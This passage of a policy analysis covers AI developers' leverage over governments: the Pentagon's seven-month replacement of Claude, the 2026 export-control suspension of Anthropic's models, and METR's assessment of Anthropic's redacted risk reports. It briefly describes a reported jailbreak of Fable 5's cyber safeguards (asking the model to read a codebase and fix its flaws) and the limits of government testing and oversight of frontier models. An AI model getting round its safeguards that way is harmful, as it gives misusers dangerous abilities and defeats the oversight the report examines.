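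| Apple, EU, 2024–25 | Legal certainty, by its own account | Delayed AI features | Some appeal of new iPhones | Launched with the law still in force |
| OpenAI, UK, 2026 | Cheaper energy and clearer copyright rules | Paused a data-centre project | Very little | No known change in copyright policy |

Meta carried out its threat to remove news, which let it keep its advertisers, while OpenAI dropped its threat to leave the EU, which would have lost it all its European customers. This fits the earlier bargaining example, in which a threat to leave is credible only if compliance would cost more than the profit at stake. Leaving a larger market means giving up more profit, so the EU should be harder to threaten than Canada. But the two cases also involved different products and demands, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of market size.

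Rival suppliers probably weakened OpenAI's position in Europe, because Google could have served OpenAI's customers. In Canada, Google's cooperation was less useful, because its payments gave publishers money but did not restore their readers on Facebook. A rival can therefore help only if it can replace what the company withholds.

A company may stay after threatening to leave because the government gave way, so staying does not prove that it was bluffing. OpenAI's agreement with California could be an example, although the evidence is thin. Altman's remark is not, because he withdrew it long before the EU settled the law. Meta's two blocks show that a government cannot safely dismiss every threat.

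Governments can also make such threats less effective. Australia did this by applying the charge to platforms whether or not they carry news. Governments might similarly tie an AI developer's duties to all its sales in a country, so that it could not escape them by withholding one model. But the Australian law is only a few months old, and the Trump administration has said it will use tariffs against taxes it thinks discriminate against American companies.

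The seven cases in the table show that some exit threats fail and that some companies carry them out, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often threats succeed. Journalists are more likely to hear about threats that chief executives make in public. These may be the least serious ones, because a company with real leverage can privately persuade a minister to drop a rule before there is any dispute to report. If so, the sample makes companies look weaker than they are. Officials can also make companies look stronger than they are, by citing a vague fear of departures to justify a concession they already wanted to make.

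## Technical dependence tested: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

In the cases so far, AI developers talked about leaving and then stayed. In February 2026 the US government ordered a frontier developer out, telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude even though the military relied on it for AI on classified networks. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on technical leverage, because it showed how long the Pentagon needed to replace a frontier model. The replacement took about seven months, and the Pentagon did not concede the disputed contract terms.

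### How Claude reached classified networks

Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. It got there through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon's cloud business (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

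The vetting gave Anthropic an advantage that had little to do with the quality of its model, because rivals without approval could not compete on these networks. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI became the second company to win approval for classified use in the last week of February, days before the ban. Anthropic's monopoly was therefore already ending when the ban was announced.

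The Pentagon mostly used Claude to assist analysts. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to weapons. Its most important role was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to collect satellite images and drone footage, then used Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Palantir had also built many of Maven's workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, so replacing Claude meant rebuilding parts of the software.

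Anthropic had limited control over the system, even though the Pentagon depended on it. The district court found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could still refuse to sign a new contract or supply newer models.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous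 warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. By refusing that language, Anthropic was now resisting a general policy on how the military buys AI, not just the terms of one contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and use a model to combine them into detailed profiles. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

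Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also objected to needing a supplier's permission. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the Pentagon cannot plan operations around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This concern about technical leverage is reasonable, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

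### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct companies to supply goods and services for national defence.

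The two threats were at odds, because designating Anthropic would push Claude out of military systems, while officials would invoke the Defense Production Act because they needed it. Hegseth may have doubted that he could manage without Claude, or he may have wanted to frighten Anthropic. He never invoked the act, so no court decided whether it could force a developer to drop its usage limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the transition, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence work.

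Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products. The Pentagon also allowed for exemptions. It was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Seven months of removal

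Some civilian agencies removed Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The speed shows that these agencies could manage without Claude for a while, but not that they had found another way to do the work they had used it for.

The military needed longer, partly because it was fighting a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban, and the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations there. The Pentagon also had to replace the model in each system separately and get security approval for the substitute. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that changing the model itself was simple, but Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take many months.

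In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, Joe Saunders, the head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's own statements describe a faster change:

| Date in 2026 | Days since Trump's order | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| June | 94–123 | About two-thirds of the transition complete |
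| 10 September | 195 | About 90% of the work on classified systems moved |
| 5 October | 220 | Use of Anthropic products has ceased |

Michael is the source of both the June and September figures. MeriTalk reported the first, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the second, which he gave to reporters. The Pentagon made its October statement in answer to questions from the BBC.

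The BBC had asked because several people said the military was still using Claude widely. People familiar with the matter told the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that the department had used Claude until the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several said Claude was part of Maven. Michael had said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The report does not date Claude's last use in Maven, so the accounts may conflict or may describe different periods.

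Even by the official account, the Pentagon finished about five weeks after its 180-day deadline. MeriTalk gives a later deadline of 29 September, which the Pentagon missed by less than a week. The removal still took well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had estimated for certification.

The Pentagon could replace Claude probably mainly because substitutes were available. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with other suppliers too. These companies already had general-purpose models that could do much of the same work. Hegseth's order also made the change a priority, so officials may have approved systems faster than usual.

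Seven months may overstate how long replacement would take in an emergency. Some Pentagon staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and a chief information officer at one federal agency told Reuters they planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. But seven months may also be too short, because "ceased" means only that people stopped using Claude, and some of them may still lack an equally good replacement.

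### The cost to each side

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the cost of the change. Reuters found staff using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had handled. Software developers lost a coding tool they liked, along with automated agents they had built on it. Palantir, whose Maven contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, had to rebuild part of its product.

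Officials say the military lost little. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reasons to say so, because Michael had led the dispute and Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon. Reuters' sources were closer to the daily work, but they spoke at the start of the removal, when the disruption was probably worst. No public test compares the military's performance before and after the change.

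Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 13 hours of revenue at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was lower when Anthropic refused, but the contract was still a small part of its business. In Culpepper and Reinke's terms, Anthropic had a good outside option.

The ban on contractors was a much greater danger to Anthropic. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm stopped using Claude for defence work within days. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But in March, according to CBS News, Amodei told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them because it applied only to work on defence contracts. In November Anthropic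 raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company could evidently withstand a long conflict with the Pentagon, but it might not have survived if courts had allowed the total boycott that Hegseth announced.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes:

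| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in California, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation temporarily | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in November | Permanently blocked | In force |

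The first statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with installed models through a back door, and now argued only that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had also denied the company due process.

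The D.C. Circuit considered a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it let the designation stand while the case continued, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority ruled that the government did not have to show malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

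The September ruling makes technical leverage more dangerous for a company to use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that, under the court's interpretation, a supplier can be a risk if it limits functions the government considers operationally necessary. A developer that refuses one military use could therefore lose all its defence work, including work for other contractors.

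Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach every government contractor. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not announced a decision. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

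The courts could limit how the government punished Anthropic, but they could not make the government depend on Claude again. A victory would help Anthropic sell to defence contractors, but even Lin's ruling for the company stated that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

### What Anthropic gained from being hard to replace

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic time and attention. The Pentagon exchanged contract drafts with the company for three months, made an offer as Hegseth was announcing the ban, and sent another draft after the designation. It would have had less reason to keep negotiating if an equally good model had been ready to install. The military also kept using Claude during the removal, under a policy that contained both disputed limits. For the work that Claude did, this delayed fulfillment of the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses by up to seven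 months.

The delay probably mattered little in practice if, as Michael said, the Pentagon did not intend to use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If it did want those uses, it could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, which had already agreed to lawful use in their defence contracts.

OpenAI's contract complicates this result because the Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic. Altman had said on the morning of the ban that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff. Public anger may explain the change, or OpenAI may have had bargaining power because the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement. The limits may also have had little force. Amodei called OpenAI's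 arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, although he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's contract.

Anthropic regained some leverage in April, when it announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws in software. Around then the National Security Agency, part of the department that had banned Anthropic, reportedly started using it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. But the designation remained in force, and in June the government used export controls against Anthropic in a separate dispute.

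It is also unclear how complete the removal is. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do. That is narrower than the department's October statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Because of the dispute, the next developer that tries to resist the Pentagon will probably have less leverage. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whichever company made it. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports Sankar as saying that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If one supplier refuses a demand, officials can move its work to a model they have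 already approved.

### A refused contract and a blocked regulation

Anthropic refused to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it was not trying to stop the government from regulating AI. The Pentagon was able to stop depending on Claude because Anthropic's rivals were willing to supply it instead. Regulators often can't switch suppliers as a buyer can. If Congress required audits and every developer threatened to withhold its models in response, replacing Claude with GPT would not help.

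Anthropic also never tried to cut off service suddenly. It offered to help with the transition, and its installed models kept working. In the earlier bargaining example, the country loses 30 a month from the day the developer leaves. The Pentagon avoided most of that kind of loss by using the old model while it installed new ones. A developer that ran its model on its own servers and cut off access overnight could do much more damage during the same seven months.

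The result may not apply to more deeply integrated AI either. Claude mainly summarised information for people who could check it or, at worst, return to spreadsheets. A government that let AI agents run its payment systems or manage its networks might find them harder to replace. But the Pentagon's task was also unusually slow because it required approval for classified networks, which most agencies do not need.

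### SpaceX and the importance of substitutes

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a useful comparison because some of its government customers have had far fewer alternatives. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel between the two men, Trump suggested cancelling government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

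Dragon was then the only American spacecraft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014, NASA had hired Boeing to build a second one, but Boeing's Starliner returned from its first crewed test in 2024 without its crew because of technical problems. Without Dragon, NASA would have depended on Russia for transport. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that most were too important to cancel.

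Musk obtained no known policy concession with his threat, and SpaceX would have lost a major customer if he had carried it out. But the government kept using SpaceX, whereas it removed Anthropic. The lack of substitutes for SpaceX is a likely reason, although Trump and Musk also later repaired their relationship.

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave the company more direct control over a military operation. Ukrainian forces began relying on Starlink for communications soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and no other satellite network could match its capacity and supply of portable terminals. Later that year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, which blocked the attack.

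| | Claude at the Pentagon | Dragon at NASA | Starlink in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Several frontier models | Russian spacecraft; no American one ready | No network of similar capacity |
| Could the company stop the service at once? | No, for models already installed | Yes, for future flights | Yes |
| What the company did | Refused two uses | Threatened withdrawal for a few hours | Refused coverage for an attack |
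| Result | Government replaced it in about seven months | Government kept its contracts | Attack did not go ahead as planned |

These cases differ in legal authority as well as in the number of substitutes. Ukraine had no legal authority over SpaceX, while the United States could use courts, contracts and emergency powers against both American companies. Still, the order fits what the theory of technical leverage would predict. The supplier was most able to impose its decision where the customer had the fewest alternatives and the company controlled the service day to day.

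The Pentagon's search for substitutes has also made SpaceX a supplier of AI models, because it now owns xAI, the developer of Grok, one of the models that replaced Claude. The military is less dependent on any single AI developer than it was in February 2026, but a dispute with Musk could now affect its AI models as well as its rockets and satellite links.

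## Government orders and the information behind them: the 2026 model restrictions

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market worldwide with a single letter. A government can evidently stop a frontier model within hours. But officials get many of their facts about these models from the companies that make them, so a company can obey an order to stop and still control much of what the government knows about its models.

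### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had limited its Mythos models to selected organisations because of their hacking abilities, but had released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos, with added safeguards to block its most dangerous cyber abilities (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Export controls let the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The government can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs such a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

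The letter to Anthropic was much broader, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this scope unprecedented. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software did not count as an export. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the restriction also covered Britons and Canadians.

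Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans at short notice. The order also applied to foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Boston, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic announced the shutdown that night. Its other models stayed available.

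### The disputed evidence

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company orally that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

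Anthropic accepted that no safeguard was perfect but objected to recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It said that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's account.

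The source of the government's information is also unclear. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this when Congress questioned him in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). If the Journal was right, officials acted after a warning from a company that invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Even if they checked the warning themselves, they might not have known what to look for without it.

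Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told his followers he could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Kessler acknowledged that the letter had not gone through the interdepartmental review that licence applications receive, but said the law did not require that review.

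### The terms of return

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The partners included US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This sequence suggests that officials wanted defenders to have the model while still considering it too risky for the public. The government was therefore giving up something it valued by keeping Mythos offline, but that did not stop it from issuing the order.

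The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

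The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

The government gained a say over future models without passing a law. How much Anthropic conceded is less clear, because the company was already monitoring Fable for misuse and had tested it with the government. The third commitment, to report malicious activity, also leaves the government dependent on Anthropic to notice that activity and describe it honestly.

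The order also prompted some European lawmakers to call Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and to say the EU needed its own AI. Each use of this power gives foreign customers another reason to find suppliers whose models Washington cannot restrict.

### OpenAI's limited release and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Agencies would use a secret test of cyber abilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The government could then examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could help choose those partners. The order set no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order also stated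 that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have made government vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one asked for 90 days of access. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* cites a CNN report that some companies had pushed for 14 days. The final 30 days is closer to the companies' number. But Mondaq describes it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, so the companies may only have strengthened one side of an argument inside the administration.

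OpenAI soon limited a release without receiving any known order. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this limit. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The request had delayed the launch by about two weeks.

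#### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026). He had set out the full argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. No single step created a licence, but the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

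The administration rejects this description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' releases. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. With that penalty behind it, the programme is voluntary only in a narrow sense.

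Still, unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one doesn't set out what companies must do to get a licence. In August the administration finished the framework but kept it secret. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the framework exempts open-source models and restricts the developer's own employees from using a new model during the 30-day review. Conner notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic's experience also shows that cooperation offers little protection. The company had let the government test Fable before launch and still had to withdraw it.

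The secrecy makes the system easy to abuse. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model is allowed to output. Conner says a president might delay one company's model and approve a rival's. In both cases the company would be the weaker party, so a study of obstruction also has to consider whether governments are abusing their own leverage.

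### What testers can see

The government needs information about models to decide which ones to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Google and Microsoft agreed to give CAISI early access in May 2026. ITPro reports that the department's announcement of the 2026 agreements disappeared from its website within days. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release, with the developers' cooperation.

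Testing a model can show whether it will help plan a cyberattack, but not whether the company uses a stronger model internally or whether its staff ignored an earlier warning. For example, the public learned of an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers (automatic filters) against chemical and biological misuse because the company chose to disclose it in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is.

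Some outside assessors have seen more. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the dangers of frontier models and has worked with several developers. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on an internal version of the August report. METR's next project examined Anthropic's data in much more depth.

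| Assessment | What the assessors used | What Anthropic controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's covert tests, spring 2026 | Publicly available chatbots | Nothing beyond its normal safeguards |
| Government tests before Fable 5's launch | The model's safeguards | Whether to cooperate |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
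| METR's study of research speed, November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | It could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

In these cases, assessors who saw more of the company's data had less freedom to publish what they found.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a government expects, and a rule that takes two years to come into force could be out of date by then.

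METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence included Anthropic's combined score across many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it was less certain about this. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

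People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the acceleration. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a chart of public models is consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models Anthropic has not released.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Readers therefore know the redacted evidence exists but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

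#### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

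This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator that must keep it secret, as agencies already do with trade secrets in other industries. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish an unwelcome conclusion weeks before its own stock market listing, which suggests that it was not simply hiding bad news. But a company with different motives could have used the same redaction power to do so.

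#### The August risk report

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

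The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how uncertain the estimate was and how close it was to the threshold at which the company's safety policy calls for further precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

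METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report in May. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Regulators who accepted either report at face value would have had a less accurate picture than METR did.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Compulsory audits would let outsiders see internal records without an invitation. The Illinois law requires them from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, could extend them nationally. METR's work is the closest thing to a trial of the idea, and it is encouraging because reviewers with access to the private risk report found a difference from the public one that ordinary readers could not have seen.

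During the trial, METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's research changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an auditor with slightly less access could have reached a different conclusion. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it was too sensitive. METR also relied on two employees whom it considered the company's best-informed researchers on the subject, which suggests that an auditor with every document could still need the developer's staff to explain them.

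METR depends on voluntary cooperation too. It runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but the companies give it free access to their models. Unless the law required participation, a developer that disliked METR's findings could refuse to take part next time.

Governments can also demand information directly. The EU's AI Office has done so since August 2026, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The results are not yet public, so there is little evidence on how complete the answers are. In the United States, thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full METR report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants compulsory reporting of serious incidents, with powers to investigate them, because voluntary reports have proved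 insufficient. Compulsory reporting would still miss any gap that the company itself has not noticed.

In-house experts can help a government ask better questions and spot evasive answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises the planned government benchmark because officials could use it to measure for themselves whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. They would then depend less on developers for facts about a model's abilities, but they would still need another source for facts about developers' internal research. Agencies that already struggle to hire AI specialists would have to find people who understand both subjects.

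### China's campaign against its technology firms

China shows how far a state can go when courts and elections do little to restrain it. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin on what would have been the largest listing to date. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it had listed in New York against regulators' wishes.

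The campaign included general rules as well as orders against individual companies. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people. By Lindblom's argument, the prospect of such losses should have deterred the government, but it went ahead.

The losses seem to have contributed to the government's later retreat. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and in 2022, as growth slowed, senior officials began promising to support them. By 2023 the campaign had largely ended. Pandemic lockdowns and a property crisis also slowed growth, so the technology industry alone doesn't explain the retreat. But the retreat suggests that a long conflict with a major industry may be expensive even for a very powerful state.

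Chinese regulators also face the information problem. China has required companies to register certain recommendation algorithms since 2022, and many public chatbots have had to pass a security assessment since 2023. Regulators can refuse a product, but the registry still relies on companies to describe their own systems. Officials can punish false answers, which makes lying riskier but doesn't help them identify which answers are false.

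An American administration could not easily copy this campaign. Anthropic won in one federal court after the Pentagon banned it, and one of its customers sued over the June export order within weeks. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute.

### From one company to the whole industry

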